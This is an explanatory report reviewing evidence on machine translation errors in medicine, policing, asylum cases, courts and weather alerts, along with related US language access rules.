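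Bad machine translations are hard to filter out, because the metrics that might detect them are weakest in these languages. Developers can limit the damage by using machine translation only for the source side of training pairs. For example, if a program translates genuine Dinka into English, the pair can train a model to translate English into Dinka. The English may be poor, but a person wrote the Dinka that the model learns to produce. Meta also paid for new human translations as training data, in a collection that now covers 108 very low-resource languages.

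## Is machine translation safe enough for patients?

In blinded tests on hospital instructions, the better systems translate English into Spanish about as accurately as professional translators. When translating into Somali and Haitian Creole, they are far more likely than professionals to make errors that could affect a patient's care. Most of the research concerns discharge instructions, which tell patients leaving the hospital what medicines to take, what symptoms should bring them back and when to see a doctor again. Researchers have studied consent forms and spoken consultations much less.

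### Early results from Google Translate

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, tested Google Translate when it was a conventional neural system. They used it to translate 100 sets of instructions (647 sentences) that emergency department staff had typed for individual patients. Bilingual translators translated the output back into English, and two clinicians judged whether each sentence had kept its content and whether any error could cause harm. The translation was accurate for 92% of sentences in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. Errors that could cause significant harm affected 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese sentences.

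One of the worst errors came from the word "hold". The instructions told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. In hospital English, this means to stop taking it for now. The Chinese translation told the patient to keep taking the medicine, and the Spanish told them to keep it. The clinicians rated both errors as potentially life-threatening. Doctors often pause a drug because they suspect it is doing harm, and a patient who followed the Chinese version would continue taking it.

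Instructions about medicines were riskier than the average sentence. In Chinese, 13 of 82 (16%) had an error that could cause significant harm. Mistakes in the original English roughly doubled the share of inaccurate translations in both languages. One clinician typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", and both translations described a mark on the patient's back. Someone reading the English would probably have noticed the typo and understood the sentence.

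*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) covered more languages with a smaller test. Twenty native speakers who didn't work in health care read translations of 20 common instructions and explained in English what they meant. The translations kept the meaning in 82.5% of cases overall. The rate was 94% in Spanish, 82% in Chinese, 68% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian, although the Farsi and Armenian figures come from only two readers each.

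In the Armenian translation, advice to take ibuprofen for pain became advice to take an "anti-tank missile". A patient would at least know that something was wrong. An error in the Chinese translation was more dangerous. The English text said that the patient's level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, was too high and that they should take no more until a doctor had reviewed the results. The Chinese translation replaced "Coumadin" with "soybeans". A patient who stopped eating soy and kept taking the tablets could suffer serious bleeding.

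### Written instructions and language models

Neither of those studies included human translations for comparison. Medical Xpress (2024) reports on one that did, led by Ryan Brewster and published in *Pediatrics*. ChatGPT, Google Translate and professional services each translated 20 standard discharge instructions for children. In Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, the machine translations were about as good as the professional ones. In Haitian Creole, the rate of potentially significant clinical errors was 33.3% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google and 8.3% for the professionals.

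The texts doctors write for their own patients are less tidy than standard leaflets. In their next study, *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) used 20 texts that doctors had written for real patients at a children's hospital. GPT-4o translated them into Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, Chinese, Somali and Spanish. Professional linguists translated the same texts from scratch and also corrected GPT-4o's drafts. A group of 42 linguists, pediatric clinicians and family caregivers then rated the three versions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

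GPT-4o's unedited output was comparable to professional translation in Spanish and Bengali, somewhat worse in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, GPT-4o had an average overall score of 2.4, and the professionals had 3.6. These averages don't show how often a translation was dangerous.

The corrected drafts did better, matching or exceeding the overall quality of professional translation in all six languages, and took an average of 7.1 minutes to produce instead of 16.8. The Somali results are less reassuring. Although GPT-4o's Somali was among its worst output, the linguists spent only 3.9 minutes correcting each text, compared with 21 minutes for a translation from scratch. The corrected Somali scored below the professional version for completeness and grammar, possibly because the linguists accepted too much of the draft. Correcting each Armenian text took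 11.2 minutes, which saved less than two minutes over translating from scratch.

*Comparing ChatGPT-4 and Human Translation of an Outcome Questionnaire*, a randomized, double-blinded study, also found that human checking helped. Almost all participants preferred the human translation to ChatGPT-4's first version. After people checked the wording and the researchers revised it, the two translations' ratings no longer differed significantly.

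Studies that looked for harmful errors in language models' translations had mixed results. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency department instructions in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*. Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. The review *Beyond translation* gives the figures for Russian as about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google. At most 6% of the sets of instructions contained a potentially harmful error, so most of the inaccurate sentences were probably harmless. Google's accuracy in Chinese had been only 81% in the 2019 study by Khoong, who was also on this team.

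A language model wasn't always the safer choice. *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (2024) tested both systems on instructions for urology patients. Translating into Vietnamese, ChatGPT got 24.2% of sentences wrong and Google got 10.6% wrong. ChatGPT did much better than Google in Spanish, and both did poorly in Russian.

Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had one professional medical translator per language rate translations into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The translators, who didn't know which system had produced each text, found potentially harmful errors from Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot but none from ChatGPT-4. But the test covered only four sets of instructions, or 12 translations per system. If one translation in five had such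 an error, a sample of 12 would contain none about 7% of the time.

*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* describes a larger pilot, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 translated 100 sets of instructions into Spanish. The physicians and interpreters who reviewed the translations flagged only one, because of a word whose use varies between Spanish-speaking countries. This is encouraging, but the pilot didn't compare the translations with human ones. And if 2% of translations contained harmful errors, a sample of 100 would still have a 13% chance of containing none.

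*Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* cites a two-center evaluation of 400 GPT-4o translations of medical reports. Most of the translations were easy to read, but some contained potentially harmful errors, and accuracy varied significantly between languages.

All these studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Wu and colleagues collected their translations in September 2024 but published their study in April 2026. Current models generally translate better, so they probably make fewer errors than these studies found, at least in well-resourced languages. But better results on news or software text don't show how often a current model reverses a dose instruction.

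### From sentences to whole leaflets

A patient needs the whole leaflet to be right, so a low error rate per sentence can be misleading. Suppose 1% of sentences contain a serious error and the errors are independent of one another. The share of 30-sentence leaflets with at least one serious error is then

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26.$$

About a quarter of patients would get a leaflet with a serious error. To reduce that to 1%, the system could make a serious error in no more than about one sentence in 3,000.

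Errors tend to cluster. A system that doesn't recognize a drug's name may get it wrong every time it appears, and a badly typed leaflet causes more errors than a clear one. If 1% of sentences contain a serious error, a 30-sentence leaflet has 0.3 serious errors on average. If these errors always came in threes, only 10% of leaflets would be affected. If they were independent, about 26% would be, which is close to the maximum of 30%, reached when no leaflet has more than one.

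Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) provide real figures for both sections and leaflets in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. They divided 34 discharge instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators scored machine and human translations of every section without knowing which was which. The machine translations came from Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a conventional neural system that hospital staff had preferred to a language model in a small trial, partly because they worried about hallucinations.

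The table shows how many sections and leaflets had an error that could harm the patient or impair or delay care. The last column shows the expected share of machine-translated leaflets with such an error if errors were independent and every leaflet had the average of about 4.4 sections.

| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Leaflets, machine | Leaflets, professional | Leaflets expected, machine |
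|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% | 26% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% | 90% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% | 96% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% | Nearly 100% |

The simple calculation slightly overestimates the share of affected leaflets, partly because errors cluster in the same leaflets and partly because the leaflets vary in length, from 76 to 1,177 words. Clustering had a larger effect on the professional Spanish translations, which had errors in as many sections as the machine translations but in four leaflets instead of eight. With only 34 leaflets, that difference could be due to chance.

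The scorers were strict, since they found an important error in more than half of the professional Chinese leaflets. They gave their lowest scores to errors such as translating "nasogastric tube", which carries food through the nose to the stomach, as "test tube", and omitting a sentence that told a patient with worsening symptoms to take rescue medication. A translation that said to expect "changes in poetry" after surgery, instead of changes in sensation, scored one point higher. Because professional translations often failed this standard too, the gap between machine and professional error rates is more informative than either rate alone. There was almost no gap in Spanish, but in Somali the machine's section error rate was seven times the professionals'.

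### Consent forms

Patients can't give informed consent to a treatment if they misunderstand its purpose. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues, 2026) tested this understanding with Bengali and Sylheti speakers in London. The participants were healthy adults who imagined that a friend or relative had myeloma, a blood cancer that treatment can slow but not cure. They read a Bengali version of an information booklet, translated by either a professional or Google Translate.

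Independent assessors who didn't know how either version was produced found 11 critical errors in the machine translation and one in the professional one. The English booklet's statement that the medicine would help to "kill as many myeloma cells as possible" became an instruction to the patient to kill the cells in the machine translation.

Yet both groups of readers had a similarly poor understanding of the treatment's purpose. Only 16% of those who read the machine translation and 15% of those who read the professional one answered both questions about it correctly. One was a true-or-false question about whether the medicines could cure the disease completely. Guessing would be right half the time, but only 39% of the machine translation group and 48% of the professional translation group got it right, with blank answers counted as wrong.

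This doesn't show that the errors were harmless. When so few people understand an accurate translation, comprehension can't fall much further with a bad one. The sample of 121 was also too small to rule out a considerable difference in either direction.

In the second part of the study, 91 of the participants had a mock consultation with a doctor and a professional interpreter. Some had an English-only consent form, while others had one with a professional Bengali translation next to the English. Of those with the bilingual form, 60% understood that the treatment wouldn't cure the disease, compared with 35% of those with the English form. Written translation therefore seems to help most when it supports a conversation.

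Hibbs and colleagues tested Google Translate, not a language model. They chose it partly because many British health organizations use it through an accessibility tool on their websites. They note that British guidelines on translating consent documents cover clinical trials but not routine cancer care.

### Spoken consultations

To translate speech, software must also turn the speaker's words into text and read the translation aloud, and either step can go wrong. Patients can't go back and check a spoken sentence as they can with a leaflet.

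In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) took 14 passages from recordings of real doctors' appointments, including each "um" and unfinished sentence. An investigator read them into Google Translate's voice mode in early 2026, and trained medical interpreters translated the original recordings. Other translators then translated both versions back into English, and a clinician who didn't know which version was which judged whether the errors were clinically significant. The table shows how many of the 14 passages had a clinically significant error.

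| Language | Google Translate | Interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

Overall, the rates were 33.3% for Google Translate and 4.8% for the interpreters. In one error from the study, "every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "if you don't have a headache every morning". A patient who heard that could skip a medicine meant for daily use.

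The exact figures are uncertain. Each language had only one interpreter, and the Amharic interpreter made most of the interpreters' clinical errors. The clinician was meant to review only passages with linguistic errors, yet the paper lists eight clinical errors in Burmese and only four linguistic ones. The linguistic count may leave out partial errors. Even so, the difference between Google and the interpreters in Arabic, Swahili and Burmese is too large for these problems to explain easily.

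Google Translate did better in a 2025 study, *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations*, which reports that it interpreted between 83.5% and 95.4% of paragraphs correctly. Interpretation was more accurate when speakers used standard pronunciation, watched the transcript on the screen and repeated anything the software had transcribed incorrectly. Patients with strong regional accents would therefore benefit less. Checking the transcript catches speech recognition errors but not translation errors.

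Systems built for clinics can do well in Spanish. In *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026), the developers of a translation app compared it with certified interpreters. Actors recorded three scripted conversations between a clinician and a patient, and nine bilingual clinicians rated the translations from 1 to 5 without being told their source. The app scored 4.70 for meaning, compared with 4.82 for the interpreters, and 4.75 for terminology, compared with 4.81. Both differences were within the margin the team had set in advance for calling the app no worse. The app scored lower for fluency, at 3.72 compared with 4.86 for the interpreters.

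The test was easier than a real consultation because it had no interruptions, background noise or badly formed sentences. The app took an average of 9.7 seconds to translate each message, so a conversation with 30 turns would include almost five minutes of waiting. A human interpreter also needs time to repeat what each person says.

General language models may translate real conversation better than Google Translate. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 20 heart and lung consultations at a hospital in Taiwan. Eight medical interpreters rated the translations of 40 exchanges for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 5. The median score was 5 for GPT-4o and 2 for Google Translate.

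This test gave GPT-4o some advantages. The researchers told it in the prompt who was speaking and in what kind of clinic, and an investigator chose the exchanges after seeing the translations. The model worked from accurate transcripts, so the test didn't measure the effect of speech recognition errors. The researchers had no human translations for comparison and didn't count clinically significant errors.

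### When the alternative is no translation

Comparing machine translation with professional translation can be unfair if no professional is available. In a university press release by Kurtzman, Khoong called Google Translate "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all". Many patients get no translation. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language.

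Delay is a large part of the problem. According to Martos and colleagues, a professional written translation can arrive within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases but more often takes several days. A patient leaving an emergency department at night can't wait that long. Interpreters for spoken conversations are easier to get, since most US hospitals can reach one by phone. But Feinberg and colleagues report shortages in rural hospitals and community clinics, especially for less common languages. On cost, Singh and colleagues estimate that a ten-minute conversation costs $6.90 to $10.60 with a phone or video interpreter and three or four cents with their app.

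A clinic without a professional interpreter may rely on a bilingual relative or an untrained staff member. Feinberg and colleagues cite research showing that such people make clinically important errors more often than professionals do. None of the studies described here compared a machine with an untrained relative, so it isn't clear which is safer. A relative can ask the doctor what "hold" means, but may leave out bad news, and may be a child.

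The case for machine translation is strong in Spanish, where the choice may be between an English leaflet and a translation with about as many serious errors as a professional's. It is much weaker in Somali, where Martos and colleagues found an important error in nearly every leaflet, and weaker still in languages such as Dinka, where much of the output has no basis in the source text. A wrong translation can also be worse than none. Patients who can't read an English leaflet know they need help and may ask a pharmacist or a neighbor, but they have no reason to ask if a Chinese leaflet mistakenly tells them to keep taking the kidney medicine.

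There are also options between giving patients an unchecked translation and giving them nothing. Khoong and colleagues recommend giving patients the English text along with the translation and a warning that it may contain errors. Taira and colleagues suggest having an interpreter read the English instructions to the patient over the phone, then having the patient explain them back. This avoids the wait for a written translation, but the patient has nothing to read at home in their own language. If a translator is available within the hour, they can correct a machine draft for the patient to take home.

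It's still unknown how these choices affect patients' health. The studies measured errors, ratings or understanding, but not whether patients took the wrong dose or returned to the hospital.

### The US rule on human review

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health care law, bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The regulation that implements it, published in the government's online code (the eCFR), requires "a qualified human translator" to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions and consent forms will usually meet at least one of these conditions. The regulation also requires providers to offer a qualified interpreter when spoken communication requires interpretation.

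A hospital that gives a patient an unreviewed Spanish machine translation of medication instructions would probably break the rule, even if it had tested the system and found it as accurate as its own translators. But the rule doesn't specify how thorough the review must be or set a deadline for it. *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery of guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), says that review should happen "as soon as practicable". That could allow a hospital to hand over an unchecked translation in an emergency and correct it after the patient has started to follow it.

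The review requirement remains in place after recent changes to the law. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), in a version current to July 16, 2026, still includes the part of the code that contains it. A federal court struck down some provisions of the wider regulation in October 2025, but these concerned gender identity, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people.

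A change to HHS's rules under another civil rights law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, may make language access harder to enforce. Title VI bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. The National Health Law Program (2024), a legal advocacy group, explains that HHS's rules under both Title VI and Section 1557 covered unintentional discrimination against people with limited English. In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced that its Title VI rules would cover only intentional discrimination. Patients therefore have one less legal basis for challenging poor language services when a hospital didn't intend to discriminate. The change does not apply to the Section 1557 requirement for human review.

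That requirement applies to health care providers, not to patients. If a patient takes home an English leaflet and photographs it with a translation app, no one has to check the translation.

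## What happens when courts, asylum offices and emergency services use it?

Outside medicine, the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. US judges have excluded drug evidence because a driver may not have understood a machine-translated question, and Israeli police arrested a man over a mistranslated greeting. Translators who work with refugees describe asylum claims that failed because of a single wrong word. These cases show how mistranslation causes harm, but nobody seems to have measured how often.

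### Consent to a police search

In September 2017 Ryan Wolting, a Kansas state trooper, stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, a driver who spoke very little English. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on the laptop in his patrol car, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen and answered aloud. Wolting gave him a warning about the car's suspended registration, then asked more questions, including whether he could search the car. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

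Police in the US can search a car without a warrant if the driver agrees, but prosecutors then have to prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, a federal judge in Kansas ruled in June 2018 that prosecutors hadn't proved this and excluded the drugs from evidence.

Wolting testified that he had typed either "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" Google Translate translated the first as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" Because "buscar" normally means "to search for", the Spanish reads as a request to look for the car. Google Translate turned it back into English as "Can I find the car?" A clearer question would have been "¿Puedo registrar el auto?"

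The court also couldn't tell which question Cruz-Zamora was answering when he said "yeah" and "go", because nobody had kept a record of what Wolting typed. An interpreter who reviewed the recording found that Cruz-Zamora said nine times that he didn't understand. He stood by the road during the search without objecting, but he may have thought Wolting was giving him an order.

Prosecutors also argued that Wolting had relied on Google Translate in good faith. The judge accepted that an officer might reasonably use it to ask for a name or destination, but not to obtain consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal, especially when the officer had more reliable options.

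Other courts have reached different results on similar facts. In a 2017 Texas case, an officer also used the words "Puedo buscar", and the court admitted the evidence. But he had first asked in English while pointing to his eyes and the trunk, and the driver had opened the trunk. In Pennsylvania, Judge Dubow (2021) wrote for the state's Superior Court that a driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates, had not knowingly consented to a search. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post by a working interpreter, reports that Google Translate turned one of the driver's answers into a phrase about "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat", and that the trooper had professionally translated Spanish consent forms in his vehicle but didn't use them.

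That same year, a federal judge in Pennsylvania also found Google Translate inadequate for obtaining consent. According to Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication*, he still let prosecutors use the fentanyl the officer had found. A driver can therefore still be prosecuted even if a bad translation invalidates their consent.

All of these stops had taken place by early 2020. A current language model would probably choose a clearer verb if the prompt explained that a police officer was talking to a driver. But a better translation wouldn't settle whether the driver felt free to refuse.

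Police forces are now using body cameras that translate speech. Delaware State Police launched a system from Axon in November 2026 that translates in both directions in more than 50 languages (Peters, 2026, *DSP adds real-time translation capabilities to body-worn cameras*). Police in Stockton, California, had introduced cameras with a similar feature by June (CBS News, 2026, *Stockton police roll out AI-powered body cameras that translate over 50 languages*). Cost has kept other Delaware departments from following the state police (Sanchez, 2026, *State troopers use AI translation tech, costs prohibit other departments’ use*).

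The camera starts recording automatically when an officer uses the translation feature, so an interpreter can check the conversation later. In the Cruz-Zamora case, nobody knew what the trooper had asked, and such a recording would have shown it. Axon describes the feature as "not a replacement for certified human translators" and recommends it for low-stakes encounters. However, officers can't always tell which encounters will stay low-stakes. Cruz-Zamora's stop in Kansas began with a suspended registration and turned into a federal drug case.

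### An arrest over a Facebook post

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a picture of himself next to a bulldozer at an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation rendered the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him. According to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017), no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest.

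A police spokeswoman confirmed to The Times of Israel (*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, 2017) that officers had arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and released him soon afterwards, when they realized the mistake. But police would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's fuller account, according to Inquirer's *Mistranslated ‘good morning’ FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), so the claim that no Arabic speaker checked the post rests on Haaretz's reporting.

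The picture probably made the false translation more believable, because attackers had used bulldozers before. An Arabic speaker could have corrected the mistake in seconds, and police who use machine translation to find suspicious posts have time to get a human translation before they act. The trooper in the Kansas stop, by contrast, needed an interpreter for a whole conversation in the middle of the night.

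In 2019 the news organization ProPublica reported that US immigration officers had instructions to use Google Translate when vetting refugees' social media accounts.

### How a translation error becomes an inconsistency

Asylum seekers often have few documents to prove what happened to them. Officials and judges therefore compare what an applicant said in an interview, in a written statement and at a hearing, and may treat differences as a sign of lying. A translation error in any of these accounts can create such a difference.

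Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking woman who said in her interviews that she had gone through an event alone. Her written application seemed to mention other people, and a US judge rejected her claim because of the discrepancy. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the volunteer network Respond Crisis Translation, later found that a translation program had changed "I" to "we" in her written statement.

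Rest of World doesn't explain why the program made this change. One possible cause is interference from Dari, a related language and Afghanistan's other main one. Pashto uses "mā" for "I" in many past-tense sentences, while Dari uses a word with the same spelling for "we". Dari is a form of Persian, which has far more text online than Pashto. In these Pashto sentences the verb usually agrees with the object, so its ending doesn't show whether "I" or "we" is correct.

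The table shows how this and two other errors could make a truthful applicant seem inconsistent. The sentences are invented.

| Detail | In the interview | In the translated statement | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | I left the house alone. | We left the house. | The program reads the Pashto "mā" as Dari. |
| Date | They took my brother in early 2021. | They took my brother in 2020. | The Afghan year 1399 ran from March 2020 to March 2021. |
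| Name | Asad came to the house. | They came to the house in August. | "Asad" is a man's name and also the month from late July to late August. |

None of the translated statements looks wrong by itself. A reader who knows no other language than English would notice a problem only after comparing the statements with the interview, and might then blame the applicant for the discrepancy.

Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported in 2023 that Respond's translators had found errors of these types in real applications, including names turned into months, wrong time frames and mixed-up pronouns. It also interviewed a Brazilian man who couldn't read or write and had filled out his asylum papers in detention by speaking into a tablet with a translation app. The app got the names of his city and state wrong and reversed the meaning of sentences. The translator who later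 helped him thought these errors had led officials to reject his first requests for release.

Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* describes another case, in which a woman said that "mi jefe" had abused her. The phrase literally means "my boss", but some Spanish speakers use it for their father. The program translated it literally, and officials at first denied her claim. The mistranslation could matter even without an inconsistency, because abuse by a father and abuse by an employer can raise different legal questions.

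These accounts are plausible, but nearly all come from one organization, which campaigns for human translation and sees cases because something has gone wrong. Asylum files are usually confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a translation error decided the outcome.

A widely repeated figure of 40% is weaker evidence still. Rest of World reported that a Respond translator would expect at least 40% of decisions on Afghan applications to be wrong if officials relied on machines. Context reported that a translator in the group estimated that 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on had problems with machine translation. Neither figure is an error rate for the asylum system, because the first is a prediction and the second is one person's estimate from his own cases.

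### Later evidence on asylum claims

*AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026), a British decision from October 2026, gives a rare account of machine translation in a hearing. It quotes an immigration tribunal's ruling in the case of a man who said he had belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood in Egypt. A witness had written a letter supporting his claim. The English version ended with an offer to adapt the text "to a formal affidavit format", which the judge recognized as the kind of thing a chatbot writes.

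The witness had said earlier that his daughter translated the letter. When the judge asked about AI, he explained that he wrote it in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it and then asked his daughter to compare the two versions. Nobody argued that the evidence deserved less weight because of this, but the judge criticized the man's solicitors for filing the letter without noticing the extra sentence. If ChatGPT had written only the translation, the tribunal might never have learned that a machine produced it.

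Machine translation can affect the evidence officials read even when they didn't choose to use it. Some governments have also set requirements that make applicants likely to use it. In 2023 the UK Home Office sent some asylum seekers a questionnaire instead of interviewing them with an interpreter. They had to answer in English within 20 working days, using machine translation or whatever other help they could find.

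Human interpreting has these problems too. Shehadeh (2026) writes that asylum interpreters in the UK often change from one hearing to the next, so the record of an applicant's story can change even when the story doesn't. He found that the Home Office tends to treat such differences as the applicant's inconsistency. EIN's *New report examines how linguistic and cultural errors undermine justice* summarizes research by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, which also found that interpretation errors affect credibility and case outcomes. None of this research measures, as a fair test would, how often human and machine translations of the same statements create false contradictions.

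The closest recent test assessed language models' answers to questions rather than their translations. In 2025, Respond Crisis Translation and Taraaz, a research nonprofit, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small the sort of questions refugees ask, in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto, Kurdish and English. Respond's *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports that linguists made 655 evaluations and found the answers less accurate in all four languages other than English, with the largest gaps in Kurdish and Pashto. One Farsi answer told a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. That advice would be dangerous even if perfectly translated, so the test is weak evidence of how accurately these models would translate an asylum statement.

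Browning (2026) warns in the *Rutgers Law Review* that immigration attorneys who don't check AI output expose their clients to faulty translations and invented legal citations.

### Courts

Courts turn to machine translation partly because they can't find enough interpreters. Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters, according to *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (Austin, 2026).

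The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises US courts, opposes any use of machine translation to interpret in a courtroom. Its guide, Spulak's *Machine Translation* (2025), also rules out using it without human review for legal forms, filings or explanations of court procedure. Outside the courtroom, staff may use it for brief exchanges that carry little legal risk, such as telling someone where the bathroom is or finding out what language help they need.

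Even a mistake in translating directions could send a person to the wrong courtroom, causing them to miss a hearing and lose the case. Spulak therefore recommends training staff to notice when a simple exchange has become complicated. Courts should also keep a record of the input and output, get the user's informed consent, and provide a way to complain.

One example in the guide shows why records matter. In a pilot that the Center's staff observed, the system kept translating "court" as a sports court. This confused visitors, and the court's employees couldn't tell why because they didn't speak the language. A glossary or a system trained on legal text should prevent this mistake.

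Other legal terms can be mistranslated in ways that mislead without sounding strange. In a US court, a "continuance" is a postponement, and the correct Spanish term is "aplazamiento". If a system translated it as "continuación", the word would suggest that the hearing was going ahead, and the defendant would have no obvious reason to ask what it meant.

There are few good tests of legal translation. Spulak cites a 2025 study by Altakhaineh and colleagues, who compared human and ChatGPT translations of legal documents into Arabic. They found that ChatGPT used imprecise legal terms and had trouble with long, multi-clause sentences, which left it unclear who was responsible for what. The guide's only accuracy percentages come from Taira and colleagues' 2021 study of hospital instructions translated by Google Translate, so they are weak evidence about current models or legal text. The case for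 keeping machine translation out of courtrooms rests more on the harm an error could do than on a measured error rate.

It is also hard to tell how many courts use machine translation. When the Center surveyed state language access managers, only one of the 11 who replied said their state used any, and that was for captions of English speech in English. But in CRLA's *Language Access Advocates’ Comments* (2026), legal aid advocates told California's Judicial Council that courts in at least 32 of the state's 58 counties had relied on machine translation at counters and other places outside the courtroom at some point since about 2020. Both findings may be right, because local courts can adopt a tool without a statewide program.

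The same advocates describe a Spanish-speaking woman in San Luis Obispo County who couldn't get information about her eviction case by phone or in person, because the court had no Spanish-speaking staff or interpreters available and its signs and recordings were only in English. A machine translation of the court's opening hours would have helped her, but an error in an unchecked translation of the deadline for contesting an eviction could have made her lose the case.

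Orange County's court wanted the speed of a machine without that risk, so it customized a commercial translation system for legal terms in Spanish and Vietnamese and hired certified translators and interpreters to check the output. The State Justice Institute, which funds court projects, credits the combination with better accuracy, lower costs and faster cases. This supports using the system for drafts, but not giving its unchecked output to the public.

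### Weather warnings

Emergency warnings leave much less time for checking. A tornado can arrive within minutes of the alert. A forecast office can't wait for a translator to read each alert, so the system has to be reliable before the storm.

The US National Weather Service used to translate its forecasts and warnings manually, which it found too labor-intensive to sustain. In late 2023 the AI company Lilt began providing automated translations, eventually in Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan (Associated Press in iNFOnews.ca, *National Weather Service to resume translating its products for non-English speakers*, 2025). The five-year contract was worth $5.8 million, according to Earth.Org Americas (*US Weather Service Set to Halt Foreign-Language Forecasts*, 2025).

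The contract for translating weather alerts lapsed on April 1, 2025, and the translations stopped. According to Eos' *Weather alert translations on hold until further notice* (2025), the government announced on April 24 that it had reinstated the contract and expected the service to return by April 28. In May, members of Congress called the gap of almost four weeks dangerous in a *Letter to NWS re Language Access in Weather Alerts and Forecasts* (2025), released by Rep. Barragan's office.

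Nearly 68 million people in the US speak a language other than English at home, but many of them also speak English well, so far fewer depended on the translations. Experts warned that some of those who did could miss a life-saving alert. A contract created this risk, and a more accurate translation model would not have prevented it.

As of August 2026, the National Weather Service still described its translation website as experimental. Its offices write forecasts and alerts in English, and language models translate them almost immediately. Professional translators and bilingual forecasters helped train the models. The agency says the translations are highly accurate but gives no figure to support this.

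Besides general quality, a test of translated emergency alerts should report separately how often the system gets the type of alert, the place, the time and the instruction right. In US weather alerts, for example, a "watch" means that dangerous weather is possible, while a "warning" means that it is happening or about to happen. A Spanish alert that confused the two could read fluently and still cause a family to wait when they should take shelter. The test should also give results for each language, since a system that translates well into Spanish may not translate well into Samoan.

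### US language access rules

The federal government used to warn agencies against relying on machine translation. In 2000, President Clinton's Executive Order 13166 directed agencies to make their programs more accessible to people with limited English. Spulak quotes Justice Department guidance from 2011 that strongly discouraged machine translation "even if a disclaimer is added". In 2021, a federal working group advised having a human translator proofread any vital information.

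President Trump's Executive Order 14224 revoked Clinton's order in March 2025 and made English the country's official language. The Justice Department withdrew its 2002 language access guidance in April. Its July 14 memo rescinded all earlier guidance issued under Clinton's order, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO designating English as the official language of the United States*.

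The memo also changed the department's advice on technology. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) reports that the department encouraged agencies to decide which services would work better in English only, and to use AI for the translations they still needed. Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* adds that the aim was to save money.

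The Department of Justice promised new guidance within 180 days, or by about January 10, 2026. It also suspended lep.gov, the website that carried the older warnings about machine translation. In March 2026 the department's *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) page still described the site as suspended until new guidance came out.

The order and the memo apply only to federal agencies, as the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out. State courts and local police that receive federal money still have duties under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The Constitution also guarantees a fair hearing, and some states, including New York and Hawaii, have their own language access laws.

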